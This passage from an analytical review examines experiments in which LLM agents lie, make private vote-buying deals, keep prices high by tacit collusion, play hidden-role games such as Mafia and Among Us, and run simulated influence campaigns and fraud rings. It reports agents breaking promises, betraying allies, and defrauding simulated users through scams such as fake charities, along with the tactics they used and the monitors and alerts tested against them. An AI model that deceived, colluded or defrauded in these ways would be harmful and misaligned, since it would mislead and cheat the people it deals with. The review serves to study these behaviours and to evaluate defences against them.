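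The 44% probably overstates how often agents meant to mislead, because Bhandary and colleagues count any mismatch between a declaration and the next action as a lie. An attack succeeds only if the attacker has more military force than its target, so calling it off is sensible if the target hears the threat and arms itself. Asking the agents for a private plan when they make the declaration, as in *When Agents Lie*, would help separate bluffs from changes of mind.

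Surprisingly, more agents survived when the prompt allowed lying than when it didn't mention lying. The survival rate was 40% versus 26% when agents had no record of their neighbours' past honesty, and 47% versus 32% when they had one. The record hardly changed how often agents lied overall, but the biosphere no longer collapsed in the runs that included it. The rate of lying is therefore a poor measure of harm to the group, at least in this game.

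The "gaslighting" in the paper's title was done by the researchers, who told the agents that green energy would restore the biosphere when it only slowed the damage. The researchers counted the agents' own lies one at a time. Their data could still provide some evidence about joint deception if they checked whether two neighbours make false declarations before attacking the same victim more often than chance would predict.

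*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that gives agents more room for private deals. Five agents decide how much to pay into a common fund, as before, but one of them is a manager who can punish or reward the others. Every five rounds they vote on who should be manager, and they can send one another private messages.

The models again differed in how well they kept their word. Across all the experiments, Qwen Plus broke 13.3% of its promises, far more than any other model. More interesting for coordination is what happened when the manager's job came with a salary of 5 tokens per round:

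| Model | Private offers per 100 agent-rounds, no salary | With salary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

These were mostly offers to trade rewards for votes. Such a deal can benefit both sides, because each token the manager spends on a reward gives the recipient 3. A manager could spend 2 tokens per round to give two supporters 3 each, and still keep 3 tokens of its salary. The other two agents would see the rewards, but not the private messages that arranged them.

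However, both sides kept only 18% of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from the vote to the reward. Voters broke 39% and managers broke 33%. Game theory suggests one reason is that, after the election, the manager can save 2 tokens a round by not paying, and its supporters can't punish it until the next vote.

These deals come closer to collusion than anything in the other games, since the agents agreed privately to benefit at the possible expense of others. But the prompt told candidates they could send private deal messages, so the deals didn't break the rules. The experiment also didn't measure whether the remaining voters held false beliefs about why the manager had won. The results are therefore better evidence that agents will negotiate favours in private than that they will deceive others together. Each version of the game ran only five times, and the paper gives no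 measure of variation between runs, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

In groups whose members all ran on one model, the first elected manager won all 27 later contests. This was less of a conspiracy than it looked, because the agents split their votes among several challengers, which let the manager win without a majority.

### When one agent corrupts the messages

Honest agents that rely on one another's announcements can lose heavily if just one agent lies. In the weakest-link game, each of five agents chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice its own. If all choose 5, each earns 5. The Claude agents in *When Agents Lie* all chose 5 in every round and never broke an announcement. If one agent announced 5 but chose 0 while the others chose 5, it would earn nothing and each of the others would lose 10.

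Computer scientists call a participant that may behave arbitrarily or maliciously "Byzantine", after a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them may be traitors. To apply this idea to LLM agents, researchers can plant an agent that announces cooperation and then does something else. The harm depends on how much the honest agents trust the announcements. Suppose that an agent in the weakest-link game believes all four partners will keep their promise to choose 5 with probability *q*, and that otherwise at least one will choose 0. Choosing 5 as well then earns it, on average,

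5*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 15*q* − 10

This is better than the zero it would get for no effort only if *q* is above two thirds. If each partner keeps its word independently with probability *h*, all four do so with probability *h*⁴, so *h* must be above about 0.90. A group can therefore stop cooperating even if each agent believes each partner is 85% reliable.

An agent that maximizes its own payoff has no reason to be the saboteur, since lying lowers that payoff by 5. A researcher would have to assign the role, so the experiment would test how well the other agents cope with a deceiver, not whether models tend to become one. Studying joint deception would also require at least two saboteurs. The researcher could then test whether they back up each other's excuses, which might keep the rest of the group trusting them for longer.

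### Prices above the competitive level

In a simulated market, stated payoffs let researchers calculate what prices would be if the sellers competed. They can then measure how far the agents' prices are above that level. Suppose two sellers with no production costs offer similar products. A seller that charges *p* while its rival charges *r* sells 12 − 2*p* + *r* units, and its profit is

*p*(12 − 2*p* + *r*)

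For any given *r*, the most profitable price is (12 + *r*)/4. In equilibrium, both sellers charge 4 and each earns 32. If they maximised their joint profit, each would charge 6 and earn 36.

The gain from collusion is thus at most 4 per seller. If both charge 5, each sells 7 units and earns 35, which captures 3 of those 4. A price only 25% above the competitive level can therefore bring the sellers most of the benefit of full collusion. When the price is 6, a seller that cuts its price to 4.5 earns 40.5 for that round. As in the earlier pricing game, the high price can last only if the sellers are likely enough to meet again.

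Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether LLM agents would reach prices above the competitive level on their own. GPT-4 agents repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. Each agent could see past prices and its own sales, and could write itself notes for later rounds. The agents couldn't message each other, and their instructions were to earn a good long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. Prices still settled above the competitive level.

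The agents wrote in their notes that they were concerned about starting a price war. Small changes in the prompt's wording had a substantial effect. When the prompt reminded agents that undercutting a rival would usually sell more units, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. This makes it hard to give one figure for how much LLM agents collude. GPT-4 is also an old model now, so the experiment is more useful as proof that tacit coordination can occur than as a guide to what current agents would do.

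High prices aren't enough to prove even tacit coordination. An agent might have a habit of choosing high round numbers, or it might not have searched long enough to find the most profitable response. As in the test for coordination described earlier, a researcher could replace the rival's real prices with a recording from another run. If the agent has been reacting to its partner, it should respond to price cuts in the recording too. The researcher could then give the agent time to learn that the recording doesn't react to its own price cuts. An agent that had kept its price high to avoid retaliation should start to undercut, while one with a habit of high prices would probably continue as before.

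None of this involves deception. The buyers in such a market are usually a formula like the one above, which has no beliefs and so cannot be deceived, and the sellers make no claims about how they set their prices. The experiment therefore shows prices rising without agreement or deceit. Such increases could harm real buyers just as much as those that involve either.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested LLM agents as sellers in a market where buyers and sellers both post offers, and a trade takes place when two offers meet. Letting the sellers communicate directly made collusion more likely, although models differed in how readily they colluded. Oversight and pressure from authority figures also affected their behaviour.

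Agrawal and colleagues define collusion as secretive cooperation that harms another party, which brings these experiments closer to coordinated deception. But a private message in which two sellers agree on a price doesn't show that they deceived anyone, because they might admit the agreement if asked. Researchers could test this by adding an overseer that asks each seller separately how it chose its prices. If both sellers gave the same false account, and stopped doing so when the overseer could no longer fine them, that would be strong evidence that they were deceiving the overseer to protect their profits. To show that they coordinated the deception, researchers would also have to stop the sellers from agreeing on a story and check whether their accounts still matched.

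## Secret teams in hidden-role games

In a hidden-role game, an informed minority secretly works against an uninformed majority. The best-known example is Mafia. Each mafia member knows who the others are, while a citizen knows only their own role. During the day, all players talk, then vote to eliminate someone. At night, the mafia kill a citizen. The citizens win if they eliminate every mafia member, and the mafia win once they are as numerous as the citizens.

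Most of the games with stated payoffs gave each agent its own reasons to lie. A hidden-role game gives several players a reason to mislead the same people, so it is well suited to studying coordinated deception. The deception is instructed, because the role requires it, and the discussion is cheap talk. Researchers often judge the deceivers by their win rate, which can be badly misleading.

### How often the mafia win by luck

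Suppose that two of seven players are mafia, the game starts with a day, and the players choose whom to eliminate at random, without discussion. Let C(*m*, *c*) be the citizens' chance of winning when a day starts with *m* mafia and *c* citizens.

With one mafia member and two citizens left, the citizens have to pick the right player out of three, because a mistake leaves one of each:

C(1, 2) = 1/3

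With one mafia member and four citizens, they have a one in five chance of winning immediately. If they miss, the vote and the following night cost them two citizens, which leads to the previous case:

C(1, 4) = 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3 = 7/15

With two mafia and three citizens, a mistake leaves two of each and the citizens lose. If they hit a mafia member, the night leaves one mafia member and two citizens:

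C(2, 3) = 2/5 × 1/3 = 2/15

The seven-player game leads to one of these last two cases, depending on whether the first vote hits a mafia member:

C(2, 5) = 2/7 × 7/15 + 5/7 × 2/15 = 8/35

The mafia therefore win 27 games in 35, or 77%, without deceiving anyone. If LLM agents won 77% of such games as mafia, that would not be evidence that they can deceive.

In *Mafia*, Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) found that the citizens' best strategy is a randomised one if no player has special powers. The two sides then have comparable chances of winning when the number of mafia is on the order of the square root of the number of players, for example around a hundred mafia in a group of 10,000. If there is even one detective, who can find out other players' roles, the mafia need to make up a fixed share of the group to have comparable chances.

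Small changes in the number of players can also change the baseline a lot. Four citizens facing one mafia member win 47% of games with random votes (the 7/15 above). With a second mafia member, the citizens win only 8%. Win rates from games with different numbers of players therefore can't be compared directly, and each setup needs its own baseline.

### Were the other players deceived?

*The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025) uses a game much like Mafia with ten agents, three of them traitors and seven "faithful". The game starts at night, when the traitors talk in private and choose a victim. Curvo ran it ten times with each of three models, using the same model for all ten agents. The first column of figures below follows from the rules, as in the seven-player example, and isn't Curvo's.

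| | Random votes | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traitors who survived to the end | 65% | 33% | 33% | 93% |
| Faithful agents' votes that named a traitor | 38% on the first day | 56% | 55% | 10% |

The traitors running on DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini did worse than they would have if everyone had voted at random, so the faithful agents must have learned something from the discussions. The traitors running on GPT-4o did better than they would have under random voting, and something in the discussions steered the faithful agents away from them. These faithful agents voted for a traitor only 10% of the time. Choosing at random, they would have done so in 38% of votes on the first day, and in 50% on the second if all three traitors were still there. The traitors' high survival rate is not conclusive on its own, because three traitors who all vote for the same faithful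 agent can often outvote six others who are guessing.

GPT-4o seemed to be the best deceiver and the worst detector, so Curvo suggests that the ability to deceive may grow faster than the ability to detect deception. This doesn't follow, because when one model plays both sides, a traitor's escape is also a faithful agent's failure, so both results measure the same thing. Either persuasive lying or gullibility could explain them. Pairing GPT-4o traitors with DeepSeek-V3 faithful agents, and the reverse, would help to distinguish these explanations. Curvo describes the findings as preliminary, and all three models are now old.

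Another approach is to study what the deceivers say. Milkowski and Weninger used Llama 3.2 for every player in their 1,100 games of *Among Us*, which had four to eight players and up to three impostors. They had Google's Gemini label each utterance from the meetings. Of those it labelled deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation, 2.2% false statements and 0.7% concealment, while the rest didn't fit a category. None of these types predicted which side would win. The number of impostors and the number of players the group ejected mattered far more.

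Equivocation was also the most common label for crewmates, who have no secret role to protect, so the labels may partly reflect how vaguely this model talks. Gemini agreed with human coders on 86% of a sample of 50 utterances, but the two humans agreed on only 73%, so the categories are not very clear.

Neither votes nor wording show directly whether anyone came to hold a false belief. The obvious remedy is to ask the players during the game. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, built a version of *Among Us* called AmongUs-X that does this at every meeting. Before anyone speaks, and again just before the vote, each agent privately states how likely it thinks each other player is to be an impostor. An impostor's deceptive efficacy is the average fall in the crewmates' suspicion of it:

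efficacy = average of (suspicion before − suspicion after)

Suppose three crewmates suspect an impostor at 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20 before the meeting, and at 0.35, 0.50 and 0.35 afterwards. The impostor has slightly lowered the first crewmate's suspicion and raised that of the other two, so its efficacy is (0.05 − 0.20 − 0.15)/3 = −0.10.

Mirakhor ran 8,718 games with 21 models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the 1,920 games where a model played against copies of itself, every model had negative efficacy, ranging from −0.167 to −0.005, meaning that impostors on average left meetings under more suspicion than when they entered. Impostors still won about a quarter of these games, which Mirakhor attributes to efficient killing and to surviving until time ran out.

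In the remaining games, different models played against each other. Mirakhor rated each model by its wins as an impostor. These ratings had a correlation of only 0.22 with deceptive efficacy, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with 20 models. Their correlation with a score that combines killing and survival was 0.47, but this is less informative because impostors win largely by killing and surviving. A leaderboard of impostor wins would therefore be a poor guide to which models deceive well. Crewmate ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with the accuracy of crewmates' beliefs.

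The impostors may have deceived the crew despite their negative scores. Meetings pool evidence, so suspicion of a guilty player should rise even if that player says nothing. If suspicion would have risen by 0.25 without the impostor's speech but rose by only 0.10 with it, the impostor deceived the crew quite effectively and still scored −0.10. To measure this effect, a researcher would need a matched baseline of the same meeting with the impostor silent.

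The software also makes deception harder by checking players' claims against its record of who was where, and it can add a note to the listeners' prompts saying that it has detected a lie. These notes may cause some of the extra suspicion. But the software makes deception easier too, because it gives each impostor a false alibi and a menu of three kinds of lie, and rejects speeches that would give the impostor away. With this speech filter on, 54.6% of impostors' utterances contained a deceptive alibi, compared with 17.8% without it. Outright lies were rare in Milkowski and Weninger's games, which had no such help. The models and counting methods also differ, but how often an impostor lies seems to depend a good deal on the software around it.

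When asked about its beliefs, an impostor may give false answers to maintain its cover, so efficacy uses only the crewmates' answers. The question might also make crewmates more suspicious than they would otherwise have been. In the games between different models, crewmates' stated probabilities were accurate to within about 2 percentage points on average. For example, roughly 70% of the players they gave a 0.7 probability of being impostors were impostors. This is reassuring, but the test is not very demanding, since an agent that gave every player the same average probability would do about as well.

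### Did teammates tell the same story?

The clearest example of a joint story is a transcript from one of Curvo's games with GPT-4o. In their private meeting, three traitors agree to kill Player 6, who has started to speak up, and to direct suspicion at Player 7. The next day, one of the traitors remarks that Player 7's constant agreement seems suspicious. Three faithful agents take up the idea, and the group eliminates Player 7, who is innocent. However, two of those three agents also become suspicious of a real traitor.

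This is coordinated deception, but the prompt told the traitors to coordinate and misdirect, and the rules gave them a private meeting to do so. The transcript is also a single example that Curvo chose as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often traitors kept to an agreed story.

Curvo's measures of coordination can't fill this gap. On every model, the traitors all voted for the same target in every round, for an agreement score of 1.00. They might have agreed on the target in private, or three copies of one model might have made the same choice separately. Closing the private channel would help to separate these explanations. Every model also scored 1.00 for deception, which Curvo defines as the share of rounds in which the group eliminates a faithful agent that all the traitors voted for. But two thirds of the traitors on DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini were eliminated, so they couldn't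 have scored 1.00 under that definition. Perhaps the calculation included the night killings, where the traitors choose the victim.

In Mirakhor's *Among Us* games, four crewmates won 94% of the time against one impostor but only 46% against two. Mirakhor attributes the difference to impostors covering for each other, but the Mafia baseline suggests that a large drop is likely even without teamwork. Two impostors need fewer kills to reach parity, and the crew has to find both of them. In Mafia with random votes, adding a second mafia member to a game with four citizens cuts the citizens' chances of winning from 47% to 8%. *Among Us* has different rules, so the figures don't carry over exactly.

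Suspicion of each impostor rose by about 0.06 per meeting when there were two, compared with 0.10 for a lone impostor. The partners may have protected each other, or the crew may just have had to divide its attention between them.

A more direct measure in AmongUs-X is the overlap between the rooms that teammates mention in a meeting. Its correlation with the impostors' rating was −0.12, so there is no sign that matching stories helped them win. But the measure is crude, because two impostors who both mention the room where the body lay will have overlapping stories, as will most of the crew. A good joint alibi may also need only one sentence, such as "Red was with me in Admin".

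Milkowski and Weninger's analysis doesn't address whether impostors coordinate, because it classified utterances one at a time. The earlier test for coordination would suit these games. A researcher could tell impostors who their partner is in only half of the games and see whether they vouch for each other more often when they know. The crewmates' stated beliefs would show whether the vouching helped.

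### When the rules call for deceit

A sceptic could accept all of these results and still argue that they show nothing about what AI agents are inclined to do. An impostor that lies is playing by the rules, like a poker player who bluffs. Game designers use the term "magic circle" for a setting where ordinary social obligations are suspended, and a model that recognises a game may behave in ways it wouldn't elsewhere.

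In *LieCraft*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) tried to meet this objection by letting agents choose their side. Five players go on three missions. Before each mission, every player secretly decides to be a cooperator or a defector, and the defectors then learn everyone's role. The players take turns playing cards that help or harm the mission. The game shuffles the cards before revealing them, so nobody can be sure who played a harmful one. Even five well-meaning cooperators will play three harmful cards by bad luck in about 9% of missions. After discussion, the cooperators vote on whom to accuse. Defectors earn a bonus if they do enough harm and the cooperators accuse none of them.

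The game used the same rules in ten settings, from a fantasy quest to a hospital where defectors secretly favour some patients. In more than 1,000 games with 12 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose to cooperate 95% of the time on average, GPT-4o 88% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 20%. Claude also had the highest overall skill rating and the best record as a defector.

The story around the game greatly affected how often models cooperated. Qwen2.5 cooperated 12% of the time in the fantasy version and 95% in the insurance version. Claude cooperated in at least 98% of missions in eight versions, but in only 76% in the fantasy version and 74% in one where the players are criminals and the "defectors" help the police. This supports the sceptic's point that models treat an obvious game differently. It also suggests that the choice of role depends on more than the payoffs, which followed the same scheme in every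 version.

Olson and colleagues also altered some open models to remove their tendency to refuse requests. The altered Gemma and DeepSeek models defected much more often, so safety training was probably part of the reason they had defected less before. LieCraft therefore comes closer to measuring propensity than a game with assigned roles does. But it offers defection as a legitimate move and rewards it, so Gemini's choices show a willingness to play the villain when invited rather than a tendency to deceive unprompted.

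LieCraft could also have provided evidence about joint deception, but the paper doesn't report whether defectors backed each other up. Defectors know one another, and they all lose the bonus if the cooperators accuse any one of them, so each has a reason to protect the rest. Olson and colleagues classified the defectors' speech and found that most models relied on steering the discussion and shifting blame rather than on false statements.

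A game can require players to betray each other without requiring them to lie. The forum post *So Long Sucker* (2026) reports on 162 matches of the four-player game of that name, which John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950. Players need allies to survive, but only one can win, so everyone must eventually turn on their allies. One commenter pointed out that a player could do this openly, for instance by offering a deal and stating the probability that they would break it.

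In 107 cases, a model's private notes contradicted what it told the others, such as a plan to eliminate Yellow alongside a public offer to work with Yellow. Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly offered to hold its allies' chips in an "alliance bank" and then kept them. It won 9% of the short games and 90% of the long ones, where the scheme had more time to work. Its opponents were weak, though, and the post acknowledges that one of them, Kimi K2, struggled to keep track of the game. Gemini told other players "You're hallucinating" 36 times. The post counts these remarks as manipulation, but some may have been accurate.

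This game has no secret team, and each model lied for its own benefit. The models came closest to teamwork when four copies of Gemini played one another. The bank no longer appeared, and the copies agreed to take turns fairly. The author concludes that Gemini cooperates with its equals and exploits weaker players. Another possible explanation is that copies of one model agree easily because each proposes what the others would have proposed.

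These games measure skill at deception, which is what matters when a fraudster gives the instructions. They probably understate that skill in two ways. First, the majority know from the start that there are liars among them, whereas a person reading product reviews may not suspect anything. Second, Curvo saw some traitors break character and tell the truth, so a poor score can reflect reluctance rather than inability. The games also overstate the deceivers' skill in one way, because the rules give them partners they can trust and, in some versions, a private channel or a ready-made lie.

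## Influence campaigns and fraud rings on simulated social networks

Unlike the citizens in Mafia, users of a simulated social network don't know there are deceivers among them, so the deceivers can pose as strangers who happen to agree. Three studies from 2025 placed groups of LLM agents in this setting. The agents were instructed to deceive in all three, but the results help show how agents work together once they have a deceptive goal, and how much working together adds to the harm.

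### Knowing one's teammates

Orlando and colleagues had ten campaign agents promote a political candidate and a new hashtag to 40 ordinary agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B. In one version, the campaign agents shared only a goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were, and in the third, they also held regular planning discussions. The researchers ran each version three times, for 50 steps per run. At each step, an agent saw up to 100 posts, half from accounts it followed and half from randomly chosen accounts.

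| | Common goal | Known teammates | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of the campaign's own network | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Share of campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Overlap in what two campaign agents re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Audience diversity | 0.624 | 0.616 | 0.613 |

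Density is the share of possible links that exist. One agent links to another if it commented on or re-shared the other's posts at least once. Ten agents can form 90 links, counting A to B and B to A separately, so a density of 0.74 means about 67 links and 0.89 means 80.

Orlando and colleagues conclude that knowing one's teammates did nearly as much as planning with them. This is true of density, but density can't exceed 1, so planning had little room to increase it. Planning contributed more to the overlap in re-shares, where the list of teammates accounted for only 0.03 of the 0.07 rise.

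It is also unclear whether the list of names caused the change. According to the paper's main text, no version gave the agents explicit guidelines for coordinating, but according to the appendix, the prompt with the teammates' names also added "explicit instructions for coordination". If so, the agents may have supported their teammates because the prompt told them to. Running a version with the names but without those instructions would show whether the names alone cause the change.

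Agents that didn't know who their teammates were still made 82% of their re-shares from teammates' posts, although teammates made up only 9 of the 49 other accounts (18%). This is probably partly because teammates wrote the posts that best served the shared goal. The hashtag may also have helped agents recognise one another, because only the campaign agents knew it at the start. Researchers could test how much it helped by giving each agent a different hashtag.

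The campaign got more re-shares from ordinary agents as its members became better organised, but its audience didn't become more diverse. Orlando and colleagues calculate diversity as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. Diversity is 1 if every ordinary agent interacts equally often with a campaign agent, and close to 0 if one ordinary agent accounts for nearly all the interactions. If everyone in an audience re-shares twice as often, the total number of re-shares doubles but the diversity stays the same.

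Among ordinary agents who shared the campaign's politics, more than 80% adopted the hashtag after seeing at most ten campaign posts that contained it. But re-sharing a post with the hashtag counted as adoption, and Orlando and colleagues point out that this doesn't imply agreement. They also didn't ask the ordinary agents whether they thought the campaign accounts were independent users. The experiment therefore measured coordination and its reach, but didn't establish that any agent came to hold a false belief.

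The agents mostly worked out for themselves whom to support and when. Several explained that they were re-sharing a post because teammates had already done so, which is a simple way to coordinate without messages. In the planning discussions, they agreed on tactics such as boosting successful posts and keeping the message consistent. Orlando and colleagues note that real campaigns use similar strategies. The resemblance isn't very surprising, since the model's training data probably included plenty of marketing advice.

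### What three runs can show

Each step took about an hour to compute, so the nine runs took roughly 450 hours, which may explain why there were so few. Orlando and colleagues didn't test whether the differences in density were significant, because three runs per version are too few. They did test the overlap in re-shares, by comparing pairs of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so three runs provide 135 pairs per version. The increases over the common-goal version were highly significant (p < 0.001). They tested the similarity of the agents' posts in the same way, using pairs of posts.

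Pairs of agents from the same run aren't independent observations. The agents in a run see many of the same posts and react to one another, so one post that happens to spread widely can raise the overlap for dozens of pairs at once. IO Factory avoided this problem by treating each matched pair of runs as a single observation.

With three runs per version and each run counted as one observation, a two-sided rank test cannot reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even if all three runs with known teammates scored higher than all three without, the p-value would be 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs per version, it could be as low as 2/70, or about 0.03.

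The 0.15 increase in density is still fairly convincing, because it is at least three times the reported spread between runs. The increase in overlap from 0.28 to 0.31 is smaller than the spread and could easily be due to chance.

### Groups with and without a leader

In the misinformation and online-shopping experiments with 900 ordinary and 100 malicious agents, Ren and colleagues compared groups that took orders from a leader with groups that had no leader. They ran each experiment ten times, mainly with the small model Qwen2.5-7B. For misinformation, they counted the likes, reposts and approving comments that ordinary agents gave to malicious agents' posts, and for shopping, they measured the malicious sellers' sales and profits.

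The leaderless groups did more harm in both settings. Ren and colleagues suggest that a leader made its followers behave too much alike, while agents without one tried a wider range of tactics. That is plausible, but the leader ran on a small model and may just have given poor orders. The team got similar results with Llama 3.1 8B, but that model is about the same size, so a more capable leader might still do better.

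Orlando and colleagues found the opposite, if anything, since their agents did slightly better on several measures when a central agent set the strategy. However, that agent combined proposals from the whole group, whereas Ren and colleagues' leader handed out tasks. A central agent may help a group by pooling what its members have learned, even if one that assigns their tasks holds them back.

The malicious agents received a lot of help in their prompt. Ren and colleagues told them that they belonged to a malicious group, that its goal was to get as many users as possible to see and share misinformation, and that they could work with its other members. The prompt also included the group's progress and the lessons other members had learned. When the researchers stopped the agents from sharing these lessons, the group did less harm.

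In the shopping experiment, the researchers told malicious buyers in the prompt that they could rate their side's products highly and competitors' products badly. The malicious sellers had more freedom. They had the same stated goal as the honest sellers, to earn the most money, but the researchers called them "bad" in the prompt and let them write plans. Removing the word "bad" would be an easy way to test how much fraud the profit motive produces on its own.

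### Is there a critical group size?

Ren and colleagues give two different accounts of how harm depends on the number of malicious agents. The introduction describes a "phase transition" in which adding a single malicious agent reduces misinformation, while adding more than ten increases it significantly. The results section instead reports that likes, comments and reposts rise steadily as the group grows from 1 to 100 agents, with each additional agent adding less once the group is fairly large.

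These accounts are partly compatible, because a drop between zero agents and one wouldn't appear in results that start at one. But the results section doesn't report any sudden change at around ten agents, so a steady rise with diminishing returns is the safer conclusion.

Such a curve could arise without any coordination. Ren and colleagues linked any two accounts with a probability of 10%. If each link lets an ordinary agent see the other account's posts, the chance that it is linked to at least one of *n* malicious agents is

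1 − 0.9ⁿ

This is 10% for one agent, 65% for ten and over 99% for fifty. The researchers kept the number of initial posts and the group's total activity constant, so a larger group spread the same effort across more accounts and would have reached more users even if its members had ignored one another. To measure what coordination adds, the researchers could compare a hundred colluding agents with a hundred malicious agents that can't recognise one another or share lessons.

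### From a public post to a payment

The study of financial fraud, *When AI Agents Collude Online*, comes closest to making that comparison. Ren and colleagues placed ten fraudsters among 100 ordinary agents that ran on Qwen2.5-32B. The fraudsters started with 140 posts based on 28 types of scam, such as fake charities and fake jobs, and could then approach users in private. The table shows the share of private conversations in which the fraud succeeded (the conversation-level rate) and the share of ordinary agents who fell victim (the population-level rate).

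| Model running the fraudsters | Conversation-level rate | Population-level rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 11.1% | 4% |
| o4-mini | 44.4% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.8% | 11% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (without extended reasoning) | 76.5% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.2% | 41% |

A high success rate per conversation does little damage if the fraudsters talk to few people. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive model in private, but DeepSeek-R1 found more than twice as many victims. DeepSeek-R1 was far more active in public, writing 1,548 comments compared with GPT-4o's 193. Ren and colleagues think this activity kept bringing its posts back into users' feeds.

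The two rates sometimes seem to conflict. With Llama 3.1 405B, 4% of users fell victim although no private conversation succeeded, so either public posts alone deceived some users or the two counts are inconsistent. Some of the percentages also rest on very few cases. The number of users that DeepSeek-V3's fraudsters contacted implies 24 private conversations, so the reported success rate of 45.8% corresponds to 11 successes.

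Models with higher scores on general tests tended to be better at fraud, though there were clear exceptions, such as o4-mini, which had the highest general score but cheated only 6% of users. Most models hardly ever refused to take part. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 0.3% of the time, while Llama 3.1 405B often took no action. All of these models are now old, so the ranking is of little use for judging current ones.

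Ren and colleagues also report that longer conversations made users more vulnerable, with DeepSeek-R1's success rate rising from 10.8% at five rounds to 60.2% at forty. The last figure matches the model's overall conversation-level rate, which suggests that the researchers counted all successes up to each point. If so, the rate could only go up, and its rise isn't evidence that long conversations make users less cautious.

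### What the private channel added

DeepSeek-R1's fraudsters cheated 41% of users when they could privately share information and strategies with one another, and 17% when they couldn't. Their conversation-level rate also fell without private sharing, from 60.2% to 35.0%. This is the best evidence in the three studies that working together increases harm, because the number of fraudsters, the model and the goal stayed the same.

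However, it doesn't show what the fraudsters used the channel for. In one published example, a fraudster directed its partners to play supporting roles in the same scam. The fraud was instructed, but the prompt hadn't assigned those roles, so the division of labour emerged. But fraudsters could also have used the channel to exchange general tips and then cheated their victims separately. A version in which they can share lessons but can't discuss particular victims would help distinguish these uses.

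To measure collusion directly, Ren and colleagues counted how many fraudsters privately contacted the same user. With DeepSeek-R1, 41% of users heard from at least two fraudsters, compared with 6% for DeepSeek-V3. The team takes this as a sign that DeepSeek-R1 colluded more.

Much of the difference arises because DeepSeek-R1's fraudsters contacted more people. They reached 75% of users, compared with 16% for DeepSeek-V3's. If ten fraudsters each chose their targets independently and at random, each would need about a 13% chance of contacting any given user for the group to reach 75% of users, since 1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75. By chance, 38% of users would then hear from two or more fraudsters, which is close to the observed 41%.

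The same calculation for DeepSeek-V3 predicts about 1%, compared with the observed 6%. By this measure, the supposedly less collusive model is the one whose fraudsters converged on the same users more than chance would predict. With only six such users, the overlap could still be a coincidence, or a few users may have looked like easy targets to every fraudster.

Another weakness is that the paper gives no margins of error. It reports DeepSeek-V3's population-level rate against the same mix of users as 11%, 12%, 15% and 18% in different places. The 18% comes from a comparison that may have run for longer, but the other figures seem to describe the same set-up. A difference of four or five points may therefore be due to chance. The gap between 41% and 17% is large enough that it is probably real, but repeated runs would make that far more certain.

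### Changing the victims

The fraud rate also depends heavily on which model plays the ordinary users. With DeepSeek-V3 as the fraudster, the population-level rate was 11% when the users ran on Qwen2.5-32B, 4% with the larger Qwen2.5-72B, and 1% with DeepSeek-V3. The choice of user model therefore changed the rate by a factor of 11, while the private channel multiplied the number of victims by 2.4 in its experiment. A result such as "colluding agents defraud 41% of users" describes one pairing of models and is weak evidence about agents or users in general.

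The number of users matters too. Ten fraudsters cheated 12% of 100 users (12 victims), 7.5% of 200 (15 victims) and 1.4% of 500 (7 victims), so the rate fell each time, while the number of victims rose and then fell. When the researchers increased both groups tenfold, to 100 fraudsters and 1,000 users, the rate after 100 steps was 16.5%, close to the 18% in the smaller simulation.

Some ordinary agents also organised themselves against fraud. They blocked and reported fraudsters, and in one conversation two of them agreed to write posts warning others. Their action list let them send messages, but they had no instruction to work together. This coordination made deception harder, but Ren and colleagues present only a few examples, so it isn't clear how common it was.

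### Warnings, bans and shared alerts

Both studies by Ren and colleagues tested ways to protect users. In the fraud study, they attached warnings to fraudulent posts and private chats halfway through the run. Separately, they had a monitoring agent remove accounts whose public behaviour looked suspicious. They also changed the ordinary agents' prompts to encourage sharing alerts about fraud. The table shows the results with DeepSeek-V3 as the fraudster.

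| Protection | Population-level rate | Conversation-level rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 45.8% |
| Warnings | 10% | 50.0% |
| Monitor that removes accounts | 3% | 6.7% |
| Alerts, with all users taking part | 2% | 12.5% |

The monitor and the alerts both had effects far larger than the unexplained differences between runs, but the warnings didn't. The conversation-level rate rose from 45.8% to 50%, which Ren and colleagues call a dangerous signal that the fraudsters had adapted to the warnings. But with about 24 conversations, that rise is one extra success. The rate could also rise without adaptation, because warnings may deter cautious users and leave the fraudsters talking mainly to trusting ones.

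The success of the alerts is hard to interpret. A prompt that encourages an agent to report fraud also reminds it that fraud exists, which could make it more careful even if nobody sends an alert. An experiment that kept the prompt but blocked the messages could test this. The protection was almost as good when only half of the users had the new prompt, which may mean that alerts reached the other half.

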